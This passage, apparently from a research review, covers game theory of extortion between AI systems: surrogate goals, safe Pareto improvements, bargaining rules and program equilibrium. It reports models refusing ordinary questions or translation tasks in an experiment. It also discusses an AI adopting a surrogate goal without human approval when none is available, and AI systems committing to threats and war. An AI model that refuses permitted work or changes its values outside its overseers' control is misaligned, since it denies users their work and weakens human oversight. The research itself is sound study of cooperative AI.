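Some systems might also mind war less, or even value the harm it does. Clifton notes that training that rewards AI systems for outperforming their opponents could favour spite, because harming a rival improves a system's relative score. Suppose the threatener in the two-system example counts each unit the target loses as half a unit gained. It then gains 45 from a successful demand instead of 30, and loses 30 from war instead of 60, so it needs the target to yield with a probability of only 0.4 instead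 of 2/3. If it counted the target's losses at more than their full value, it would want war for its own sake and would attack even a target that could not respond to threats.

### Peace through tribute

In Fearon's model, when two states know everything about each other, the one making the demand asks for the most the other would give up to avoid a fight. The other state accepts, so there is no war, and the state making the demand gets almost all the benefit of avoiding one. In the two-system example, a threatener that could make a single binding demand would ask for just under 60 units. It would end up with almost 160, and the target would keep slightly more than 40.

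A peaceful settlement can therefore be tribute, a payment that one side makes only to avoid an attack. Fearon's argument explains why both systems would prefer a split of 130 and 70 to war, but this preference is also why the extortion works. The argument gives the target no reason to expect an even split. Both systems also preferred the original 100 units each to war, so the threatener has to make its threat credible before the target will accept less.

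Measures that make war less likely may also make extortion easier. A threatener with better information about its target can better judge how much it can safely demand. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead systems to threaten more often and increase the total losses from conflict. Even a long peace between two systems would not rule out extortion between them.

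## Making a carried-out threat harmless to the target

Fearon's argument explains why both systems have a reason to settle, but not which one should give way. Some researchers leave that question open and look for ways to reduce the harm done when a target refuses and the threat is carried out. If the threatener could carry out its threat without harming anything the target's makers value, those makers would lose much less from a failure to agree, whoever was to blame.

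### Surrogate goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work at the centre, a London research organisation concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

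In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere. Alice might still pay him, because the sphere would be horrendous by her new standards. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive.

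The sphere has to be something that almost never occurs otherwise, so that caring about it doesn't distort the rest of Alice's behaviour. She could also care only about spheres made to carry out a threat, but she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade. Bob might still threaten both her life and the sphere to put as much pressure on her as possible. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice mind larger spheres more, so that Bob could raise the stakes by planning a bigger one.

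### Burning instead of war

In the two-system example, the surrogate goal could be to prevent the threatener from burning 60 of its own units. The target treats a threat to do this exactly as seriously as a threat of war. The threatener loses 60 units either way, but burning leaves the target's resources intact.

| Outcome | Threatener holds | Target holds, without the surrogate goal | Target holds, with it |
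|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Threat, and the target yields | 130 | 70 | 70 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | 40 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose the threatener makes its demand and the target refuses one time in ten. Without the surrogate goal, the target holds 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 units on average. With the goal, it holds 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73. The threatener averages 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 40 = 121 in both cases.

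The target still loses 27 units on average, all of it tribute. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't prevent this loss, and that an extortionist could use what it collects to grow stronger, so he recommends combining them with other defences. The scheme saves more when refusals are common. Against a threatener that makes its demand however likely refusal is, a target that yields with a probability of 0.65 would lose 19.5 units on average with the scheme, compared with 40.5 without it.

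The scheme works only if the target yields to threats of burning as often as it would have yielded to threats of war, so it has to mind the burning as much as it minds war. The makers might want the target to refuse every time, since the burning doesn't harm them. But a threatener that foresaw this would gain nothing by threatening to burn its own units, and would go back to threatening war.

A threat to burn resources is no easier to make credible than a threat of war, and it needs the same kind of commitment device.

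### Improvements that need no forecast

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They consider players who each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, each player would tell its representative to play the original game as well as it can. The players could instead agree to rule out some strategies and have their representatives value the outcomes differently than the players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether such instructions can improve on the default without anyone estimating how the representatives will play.

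A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is safe if this holds however the original conflict would have gone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it as a rule f that changes both sides' strategies. If p is the pair of strategies they would have used and U gives their payoffs, then

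U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

must hold for each player and for every possible p, and at least one player must do strictly better for some p. The surrogate goal in the two-system example meets this condition as long as the threatener switches to the new threat and neither side changes its demands or its readiness to yield. In every row of the table, each side then holds at least as much as before, and the target gains 60 units in the last one. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair or on how likely the target is to yield.

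Other schemes could spare both sides. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of a lottery like the one Clifton describes, in which each side has the same chance of winning as in the war it replaces.

### Why the threatener would switch

In the two-system example, the threatener's average stays at 121 whether or not the target adopts the surrogate goal, so it has no reason to object to the goal. It also gains nothing by switching to the new threat, and might keep threatening war out of habit or caution.

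The target could offer the threatener a small inducement. Suppose the target yields to a threat to burn 59 units as readily as to a threat of war, in which the threatener would lose 60. The threatener then averages 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 41 = 121.1, slightly more than it would by threatening war, and the target still averages 73. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni calls a policy like this "concession-equivalent". The target doesn't need to change its preferences in general, as long as it responds to the two threats this way. The target could instead yield slightly less often to threats of war, but this could lead to more wars if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal.

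Baumann argues that the change to the target's goals should leave threats about as attractive as they were. If it makes threats less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish the target for it by harming what the target originally cared about. If it makes them more attractive, the target will face more of them.

This balance is hard to strike when the target doesn't know how much the threatener would lose in a war. A threatener that would lose only 10 units in a war won't switch to threatening to burn 60. One that would lose 90 would rather burn 60, but it would also make threats more readily. It would threaten war only if the target were more than 3/4 likely to yield, but would threaten burning if the target were more than 2/3 likely to yield. A target that yields 70% of the time would have been safe from this threatener before and would now lose 21 units on average. Baumann lists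 private information of this kind as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and later modeled it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019). Asking the threatener to burn less would persuade more of those with little to lose in a war to switch, but would also reduce what the rest risk by attempting extortion.

### Experiments with language models

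Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether developers can get a language model to respond to surrogate threats in the intended way. They know of no earlier experiments on the idea. The surrogate goal they chose was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then checked and corrected them by hand. In the ordinary version of one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount instead.

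Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, while some models seemed unwilling to give in to any threat. Either tendency would have made the test uninformative, so the team instructed the models to ignore harmless threats and to consider that giving in is sometimes rational.

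They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program asks the model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into the ordinary version, and then asks for a response to the translation. Each step is a separate conversation.
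- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This adds training for the translation step.

The separate conversations keep the model from taking the threat less seriously on the grounds that burning money would not hurt its user. If the detection and translation are perfect, the model receives only an ordinary threat, so it has to respond as it would to any other.

For each scenario, the team compared how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat with how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. They sampled 20 answers from each model, squared the difference between the two rates, and averaged the squares over the scenarios. A drop from 60% to 50%, for example, gives a squared difference of 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 3 percentage points. Because small samples exaggerate differences, the team subtracted an estimate of the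 sampling error, which made some scores negative.

Fine-tuning matched the intended responses best, three-step scaffolding came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The order was the same for all the models tested. The evidence for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, is incomplete because it refused to do the translation so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave valid results for the three-step method.

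Scaffolding had the smallest side effects. To measure these, the team wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and checked how much each method changed the models' behaviour.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written-out reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
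| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without written-out reasoning | Over 10 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues think a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances. Scaffolding and fine-tuning barely changed the models' responses to ordinary threats and had little or no effect on their scores on standard tests of ability. Prompting made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores showed no such drop.

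These models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The team had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from the same period. The exact scores may therefore be a poor guide to current systems. The advantage of separate conversations should carry over better, because it depends on what information the model has when it decides.

The task was also easier than a real encounter. Every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real target could also take countermeasures, such as running advertisements to answer a smear campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. No one played the threatener, so the experiments don't show whether one would switch to the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could measure how much other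 agents extract with each type of threat.

### Convincing a stranger

The threatener chooses its threat based on what it believes the target cares about, so a target could try to fake a surrogate goal and ignore any threat against it. A threatener that suspects this will threaten war instead, even if the surrogate goal is real. Baumann notes that a target with a real surrogate goal is then no worse off than if it had never adopted one, because it still cares about its original goals and responds to threats against them as before.

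Even a small doubt means the inducement has to be large. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 5% chance that the goal is fake, in which case the target would never yield to burning. It then expects the target to yield to that threat 85.5% of the time instead of 90%. For its average to return to 121, it would have to lose only about 32 units by carrying out the burning. The threat would then be worth making even against targets that yield only 55% of the time, whereas a threat of war needs a yield probability above 2/3. The target would therefore gain protection from war but become easier to extort.

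A target that has adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, because a threat to burn resources would hurt it by its new standards. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the system with the goal from the start. He hopes that advanced systems could check for the goal by running faithful simulations of each other, but a system from another civilisation might not have enough information about the target to do this.

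The threatener would also have to understand the scheme. A message saying "we mind if you burn your own resources as much as we mind war" would look absurd to a threatener that had never considered surrogate goals. Burning resources is at least easier to explain than a sphere of a particular width, and it automatically destroys something the threatener values. Baumann speculates that threateners might even explain the idea to their targets, presumably in return for slightly better terms. This is conceivable if they understand it better than their targets, but threateners gain little from the scheme and have little reason to explain it.

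### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues examine when each side would choose a safe Pareto improvement on its own. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other's code. The program contains a default strategy, which is how the player would have bargained anyway. If both programs allow renegotiation, they compute the outcome of their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player expects to do at least as well with such a program as without one, provided the player is certain that the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

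The two sides might still insist on different improvements, which would restart the dispute. The proposed solution is for each program to name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and for both to choose from the overlap. Under further assumptions about what the players believe, this guarantees each at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where neither side could gain without the other losing.

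In the two-system example as first set out, the efficient outcomes are peace, with 100 units each, and a split of 130 for the threatener and 70 for the target. The guarantee is therefore 100 for the threatener and 70 for the target. After a refusal, the target might destroy 30 of its own units instead of the two sides going to war. Each side would then have what it would have had if it had given way completely, so neither would gain by being stubborn.

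But a threatener that is sure to keep 100 units after a refusal risks nothing by making a demand. Its threshold falls from 2/3 to zero, and it will threaten any target that might yield. In his agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026 according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

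He is unsure how to make that condition precise. One version requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. A stricter version requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% of the stakes meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the scheme. The threatener in the example would also fail the second if it made its demand only because a refusal would now do little harm.

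The agenda also defends the assumption that nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate. If one side withdraws its offer from anyone who bargains harder because of it, the other has no reason to bargain harder. But the other side might rely on cruder information, such as whether its opponent uses these schemes at all, and bargain harder with everyone who does. DiGiovanni adds that the 2024 paper's second algorithm needs reworking because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally and so can be exploited.

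The proofs also assume that the players commit independently of each other. DiGiovanni writes that unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds when one side commits first, but that this needs checking. Each program also has to verify how the other would have acted against a different opponent, which may be difficult for systems built on unrelated principles. He suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, since the threatener might only need to verify the goal itself.

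### Keeping the goal and keeping the option

A surrogate goal also has to survive in a system that can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky rejected the idea because the modified system would have reason to modify itself again. Since it cares about the platinum sphere, it has the same reason to protect the sphere with another surrogate goal as it had to protect its original goals. It might also delete the surrogate goal so that nobody could target it.

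Baumann replies that the system could fix its new goals in place, for example by valuing their preservation for its own sake. He admits that this may be unsatisfactory, because the system might later find a good reason to change its goals and be unable to. An updateless system could avoid the problem because it doesn't need to acquire a new goal. It would treat burning as seriously as war if that were the best policy from the outset.

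Developers can also prevent a system from ever adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could not get approval for a surrogate goal. He suggests letting the AI adopt one without approval when it cannot consult anyone. He thinks advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but that a hasty early commitment could rule them out. The centre plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments, and he reports that the models it has tried reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

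The order of decisions may also matter. A target that first adopts a surrogate goal and then decides how often to refuse will take the threatened burning seriously. If it sets its refusal policy first, knowing that it will later make carried-out threats harmless, it has a reason to refuse more often. DiGiovanni therefore considers it arguable that surrogate goals work only if a system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A system in a commitment race might not have time to do this.

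## Where a hard bargain ends and a threat begins

Under several of the policies described so far, the target refuses threats but stays open to trade, so it needs a test to tell them apart. If the test is too broad, the target will reject good deals, and if it is too narrow, the target will give in to any extortionist who words a demand as an offer. If the two systems use different tests, they can go to war while each believes it is resisting extortion.

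Payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the two have the same payoff structure, because in both the parties negotiate a payment that leaves each better off than the worst outcome. In the two-system example, avoiding war saves 120 units, and the demand for 30 could pass for a proposal on how to share the saving.

### Harm compared with a default

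*Extortion and trade negotiations* turns the idea of a baseline, which it calls the default, into four conditions. A demand is extortion if:

- the threatener does best when the target yields;
- yielding leaves the target worse off than the default;
- carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than either backing down or the default;
- carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

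The two-system example meets all four conditions if the default is 100 units each. The last condition separates extortion from ordinary haggling. Sellers often threaten to walk away, but a buyer who lets them go is no worse off than before. Whether a demand is fair makes no difference, and many boycotts of the civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on the default.

The line is hard to draw because the parties often disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, the default was arguably nuclear war, and compared with that, almost no demand would count as extortion.

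Negotiators also try to shift the default. An envoy may say that he bears no ill will, but that his president is crazy and needs some concession to calm down. An AI system could do the same by launching armed probes that it claims it can't recall, then asking for help keeping them satisfied.

One way to set the default is to use the situation just before the negotiation. Richard Kennaway defended this in the comments on *Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong, 2013), arguing that both sides know what that situation was. Vladimir Nesov replied that a landslide might already have been heading for someone's uninsured house when the talks began. The owner's situation was then getting worse anyway, and Nesov asked how an opponent's way of making decisions differs from the landslide. If a threatener had decided on war before it sent its message, the target was already heading for 40 units.

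If the default is what each agent would do in pursuit of its own ends, then a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion, because a pure egoist would not help by default. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concedes this, although most people benefit from the law. The essay suggests that what matters may be whether a practice leaves the average agent better off than it would be without it. A society can judge its laws this way, but the test is hard to apply to two systems that meet once and belong to no society.

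Even a signed contract can leave the default open. In an example from *Semi open thread blackmail*, one agent agrees to make another a car for £100. The contract doesn't specify the colour because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, so nobody would expect green. The maker then threatens to use green unless the buyer pays more, which could be seen as breaking the agreement or as bargaining over a detail. Kennaway thought the case was easy to decide, since both sides had reasonably presumed that the car would be black. Systems from separate civilisations may not share such presumptions.

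### Harm that only a response makes worthwhile

The second test in the definition of extortion used so far is whether the threatener would do the harm if the target could not respond. In Armstrong's example, a baron threatens to publish love letters that would embarrass both him and a countess. Armstrong made the demand as mild as he could, with the baron offering to return the letters if she spends an evening talking things over. Yudkowsky answered that this is still blackmail, because publishing would hurt the baron too and he wouldn't do it if the countess ignored such threats.

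In Armstrong's harder case, the owner of a bauble that can save a civilisation from certain death commits to rejecting any offer below 99.9% of everything the civilisation has. Compared with the default this is trade, since the civilisation would have died anyway. But the owner would lose a fortune by turning down 99%, and makes the commitment only because the buyer may respond by offering more, so the ultimatum looks like extortion by the second test. Yudkowsky treated the case as a dispute over how to divide the gains from trade, and left open whether this and blackmail would turn out to be the same problem in a finished theory.

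The second test also has a loophole. A threatener could alter itself to enjoy war, and its message would then count as a warning. To close it, the target would have to work out whether the threatener would have altered itself if nobody could have responded to the change, which requires knowing an unfamiliar system's history.

Under a third test, the target faces extortion if a reputation for refusing would serve it better than a reputation for accepting, and trade if the reverse is true. But a buyer also gets better prices if it is known never to pay more than a tenth of what something is worth to it, so this test would classify most sellers as extortionists. Oscar Cunningham suggested to Armstrong a similar definition, in which blackmail is a commitment that makes the other side wish it had committed earlier to refusing. Armstrong replied that this covered every example he had come up with.

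Cunningham then concluded that blackmail is simply a problem of dividing gains. If a seller values an object at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000, trading it creates £991 for them to divide. With the letters, the baron and the countess can each contribute whatever secrecy is worth to them and then divide the total. The obvious division is for each to take back their own money, which amounts to destroying the letters without payment. By asking for more, the baron demands an unfair share.

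In the two-system example, each side would put 60 units into a shared pot, and the threatener would demand 90 of the 120. A target that always insisted on a fair share would refuse, without having to decide whether the demand was a threat. Nesov had earlier suggested that "blackmail" might only be a name for the feeling that one shouldn't cooperate. Another commenter compared that feeling to turning down an unfair offer in the Ultimatum game, which Nesov found a satisfactory explanation. The target still has to know what is fair, though, and letting each side take back its own 60 is obviously fair only if both agree that each owned 100 to begin with.

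### A disputed star

Suppose 30 of the 200 units in the example are a star system where the target has begun to build. The threatener also claims the star and sends the message "leave or we fight". If the target leaves, the threatener holds 130 units and the target 70. If it stays, war leaves each with 40. Who owns the star changes the baseline but not these outcomes.

| Owner of the star | Baseline, threatener and target | The message under the four conditions |
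|---|---|---|
| The target | 100 and 100 | Extortion, because leaving costs the target 30 units |
| The threatener | 130 and 70 | Defence of a claim, because leaving returns the target to its baseline |
| Nobody | 100 and 70 | Not extortion, because leaving costs the target nothing it owned |

The second test has the same result in every row. The threatener would lose 60 units in a war to win a star worth 30, so it would not fight if the target were unable to respond. On this test alone, even a system defending its own star is making an extortionate threat. Ellsberg grouped blackmail and deterrence together as coercion, the use of threats to influence someone's choice. But a target that ignored all such threats would also ignore fair warnings against trespassing, and could hardly expect others to heed its own warnings.

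If the threatener could take the star in a small war and lose only 10 units, it would fight whether or not the target could respond, so refusing to give in would not deter it.

The dangerous case is when each system sincerely believes it owns the star. Each regards the other's message as extortion, each has a policy of refusing extortion, and they lose 120 units fighting over 30. According to *Extortion and trade negotiations*, choosing some default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know the default. Strangers would need a rule that both could guess in advance. "First to arrive" is easy to check but rewards whoever sends out the most probes. "Nearest" is harder to manipulate but gives no clear answer for a star halfway between them.

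### How threats shift a settlement

If the two systems negotiate, what would happen if talks failed affects what they agree on. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash defined a bargaining problem by the outcomes the parties could reach together and a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Esteban and Sakovics describe this point as the result of a presumably wasteful interaction after talks collapse, a description that fits war well.

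Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, or, as Ray and Vohra (2024) put it, of their payoffs net of that point. With 200 units to divide, let the disagreement point give the threatener a and the target b. The threatener's share x then maximises

(x − a)(200 − x − b),

which gives

x = 100 + (a − b)/2.

If war leaves each side with 40 units, the solution is 100 each. Equal destruction gives the threatener no leverage, however severe it is. If war leaves the threatener with 80 and the target with 20, the solution is 130 and 70, the same tribute of 30 units as in the two-system example.

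In 1953 Nash extended the model so that each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. Only the difference between a and b affects the division, so each side picks the threat that leaves it furthest ahead of the other, or least far behind. Suppose the threatener would lose 10 units by starting a war and the target would lose 60. The disagreement point is then 90 and 40, and the threatener gets 125. If the target binds itself to retaliate, and the threatener would lose another 50 as a result, the disagreement point becomes 40 and 40 and the division returns to 100 each. In this model the two sides always agree, so neither carries out its threat.

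Nash's result seems to conflict with Fearon's, in which a state making a single final demand gets almost all the benefit of avoiding war. The results differ because Nash's players bind themselves only to their threats and still have to negotiate the division. To extract tribute by threatening a war that would hurt both sides equally, a party must bind itself to its demand as well as its threat.

Nash's model still rewards players for building weapons. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor considers a closely related rule for players who can pay each other. If one player gains an option that costs it nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first can demand $500 for not using it. Each player therefore has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting the others, even if nobody ever uses them.

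### Two fair-minded systems at war

Two AI systems that try to enforce fairness can end up at war if they define it differently. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule from 1975. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

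The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain. In the two-system example, where units can pass freely from one side to the other, the two rules produce the same division. They differ when one side can make use of more than the other.

Suppose two systems find 100 unclaimed units, of which the first can use all and the second at most 50. If they fail to agree, neither gets any. The Nash solution gives each system 50, because an equal split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could use, so the first gets about 66.7 and the second about 33.3.

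| Rule | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Each insists on the rule that favours it | 66.7 | 50 |

The claims in the last row total 116.7 units, but only 100 exist. Both systems can defend their rule. The first can say that whoever has more use for the find should get more of it. The second can say that its limit of 50 is irrelevant, because an even split doesn't exceed it. Each sees the other demanding 16.7 units too many, though neither is attempting extortion. If both have bound themselves to fight bullies, they go to war over that difference and, as before, lose 60 units each, or 120 in total.

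Kokotajlo does not claim that war is the likely outcome. It would require both systems to commit themselves before learning what the other considers fair, as they might in a commitment race. A system that followed Yudkowsky's proposal and refused unfair demands only often enough to make them unprofitable would sometimes avoid the war.

### Dividing without rewarding threats

In Nash's 1953 model, a side may choose a fallback it would never want to carry out, only because it knows the other will settle. The first remedy Diffractor suggests in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* is to accept as the disagreement point only fallbacks that form a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly using a shared random signal, from which neither side would gain by departing alone. The two sides then split equally whatever they gain by agreeing.

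Peace at 100 each is such a fallback in the two-system example, since either side would lose 60 units by attacking. But war can also be one if each side expects the other to attack regardless. If war would leave them with 80 and 20, using it as the fallback again results in a division of 130 and 70. Diffractor acknowledges that there are usually many equilibria and no principled way to choose among them.

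A commenter also objected that a policy-based agent is free to commit to an extreme fallback if it does best by doing so, and that it is not absurd to expect this. The commenter added that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, so that a more favourable fallback became an equilibrium.

In 2022, Diffractor proposed a more developed rule, the ROSE value. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two sides that can pay each other, it works as follows:

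1. One side moves first and openly fixes its action. The other would respond with whatever suits it best.
2. The first side pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead, and keeps the rest. It picks the action that lets it keep the most.
3. The second side then proposes the best outcome overall. It guarantees the first side the amount from step 2 and takes what is left.
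4. The calculation is repeated with the order reversed, and each side gets the average of its two results.

If T is the largest possible total, and S₁ and S₂ are the most that each side could keep by moving first, the first side's ROSE value is

T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

In the example, the war leaves the threatener with 80 units and the target with 20. If the threatener moves first and stays peaceful, the total is 200 and the target could get 100 by acting in its own interest, so the threatener keeps 100. If the threatener attacks, the total is 100 and the target gets 20 whatever it does, so the threatener keeps only 80. The threatener therefore prefers peace. The target can also keep 100 by moving first, so the ROSE value is 100 each, whereas Nash's model gives the threatener 130 and the target 70.

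The property Diffractor most wanted was threat resistance, which means that letting players destroy each other's holdings at no loss to themselves, alongside any other action, should not change the outcome. Suppose the threatener acquires a weapon that destroys 60 of the target's units at no loss to the threatener. Firing it lowers both the total and what the target could get by acting purely in its own interest by 60, so the threatener can still keep only 100. In Nash's model, the same weapon would gain the threatener 30 units.

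The ROSE value also guarantees each side at least what it could secure without the other's cooperation. Diffractor proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of such properties in a simple case, where one side acts and the other can only pay. Extending the proof to cases where both sides act requires assumptions that Diffractor found less obvious.

The protection is weaker against a threat that depends on what the target does, such as "leave the star or we fight". Suppose the target owns the star and the threatener moves first by making this threat. The target's best response is to leave and keep 70 units, so the threatener can keep 130. If the target moves first, it commits to staying and each side keeps 100. The ROSE value is the average of these two outcomes, 115 for the threatener and 85 for the target.

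So the threat still earns the threatener 15 units, but threatening a more destructive war would earn it no more, because the gain depends on the value of the star, not on the harm threatened. If the target could make a matching threat against a star of equal value, the division would return to 100 each. Diffractor expects that if both sides became very good at conditional threats, the result would resemble tossing a coin to decide who gets their way.

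To use the rule, both sides must know each other's options and payoffs, measure value in a common unit and be able to pay each other. They must also accept that averaging over the two orders is fair. Without a common unit, there can be several ROSE divisions, and the sides may disagree about which to adopt. Diffractor tentatively suggests bargaining again over that choice, and hopes that each round will leave less to disagree about.

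Both sides must also have chosen this rule over its rivals. If a unit is worth the same to both systems, the first takes all 100 unclaimed units when it moves first, and the second takes 50 when it moves first. On average, the first gets 75 and the second gets 25. If the first system insisted on this division and the second on Nash's, they would claim 75 and 50 units, a total of 125. That is more than they claimed when the first insisted on Kalai–Smorodinsky.

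## Whether systems of separate origin can read each other's decision procedures

Even if two systems agreed on what counts as extortion, each would need to know how the other responds to it. Refusal deters only a threatener that can tell which targets would refuse. If all targets look alike to the threatener, it decides whether to make a demand based on how many of them it expects to yield, so a target that would refuse is as likely to be threatened as one that would yield.

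### Programs that read each other

In the ideal case, each system can see the other's complete source code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting normally pays better whatever the other player does. Suppose both players hand in the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both then cooperate, and a player who switched to any other program would face defection.

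Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In this case, a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least its threat point, which is the most it can still get when the others try to minimize its payoff.

In the two-system example, the target can hurt the threatener most by refusing every demand, but the threatener can still keep 100 units by making no demands. Leaving aside an unprovoked attack, the threatener can hurt the target most by demanding 30 and fighting if refused, but the target can still keep 70 by yielding. These amounts, 100 and 70, are the threat points. The theorem rules out war, which leaves each side with 40, but allows everything from 100 each to 130 for the threatener and 70 for the target. If the threatener made its demand half the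 time and the target always yielded, the threatener would average 115 and the target 85.

The table gives a pair of programs for each of the two extremes.

| | Threatener's program | Target's program | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | If the target's program would yield, demand 30 and fight after a refusal. Otherwise stay quiet. | Refuse every demand. | 100 and 100 |
| Tribute | Demand 30 from any target, and fight after a refusal. | If the threatener's program would make its demand even of a target that always refuses, yield. Otherwise refuse. | 130 and 70 |

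Both pairs of programs are equilibria. In the peace pair, the threatener cannot get more than 100 units with any program against a target that refuses everything, and the target already keeps all it has. In the tribute pair, the target would fall from 70 units to 40 if it switched to a program that refuses, and the threatener already has the most it can get. The two sides see each other's code equally well in both cases, so transparency alone does not protect the target.

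In each pair, one program adapts to the other's code while the other program ignores what it reads, and the system that submitted the unresponsive program gets the outcome it prefers. If both systems submitted unresponsive programs, they would go to war with full knowledge of each other's code. The commitment race therefore continues in the choice of program even when code is visible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise finds no obvious solution for agents that can simulate each other perfectly, and says it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the target.

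Transparency helps more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the extortion game, because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium without it. In the extortion game, both extremes are Nash equilibria even if neither system can read the other's decision procedure.

### Code written by strangers

Tennenholtz's programs are fragile because they compare text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version of the cooperating program, the two versions will defect on each other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) expects separately built AI systems to differ much more than that, if only because they serve different purposes. Systems built by two different civilisations would also be written in different programming languages.

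The programs in the table avoid this problem because they respond to what the other program would do, regardless of how that program is written. But each system must then prove what the other would do or run its code to find out.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that defects unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too. Two copies of it cooperate if the length limit is high enough, although each might seem to be waiting for the other to go first.

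The systems in the scenario may be unable to prove how each other will act, since Cooper and colleagues warn that it could be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. The outcome would then depend on what a program does when it finds no proof. A threatener that makes its demand only if it can prove that the target would yield will leave alone any target it cannot read. One that makes its demand unless it can prove that the target would refuse will threaten every target it cannot read, which benefits the threatener if more than 2/3 of them yield.

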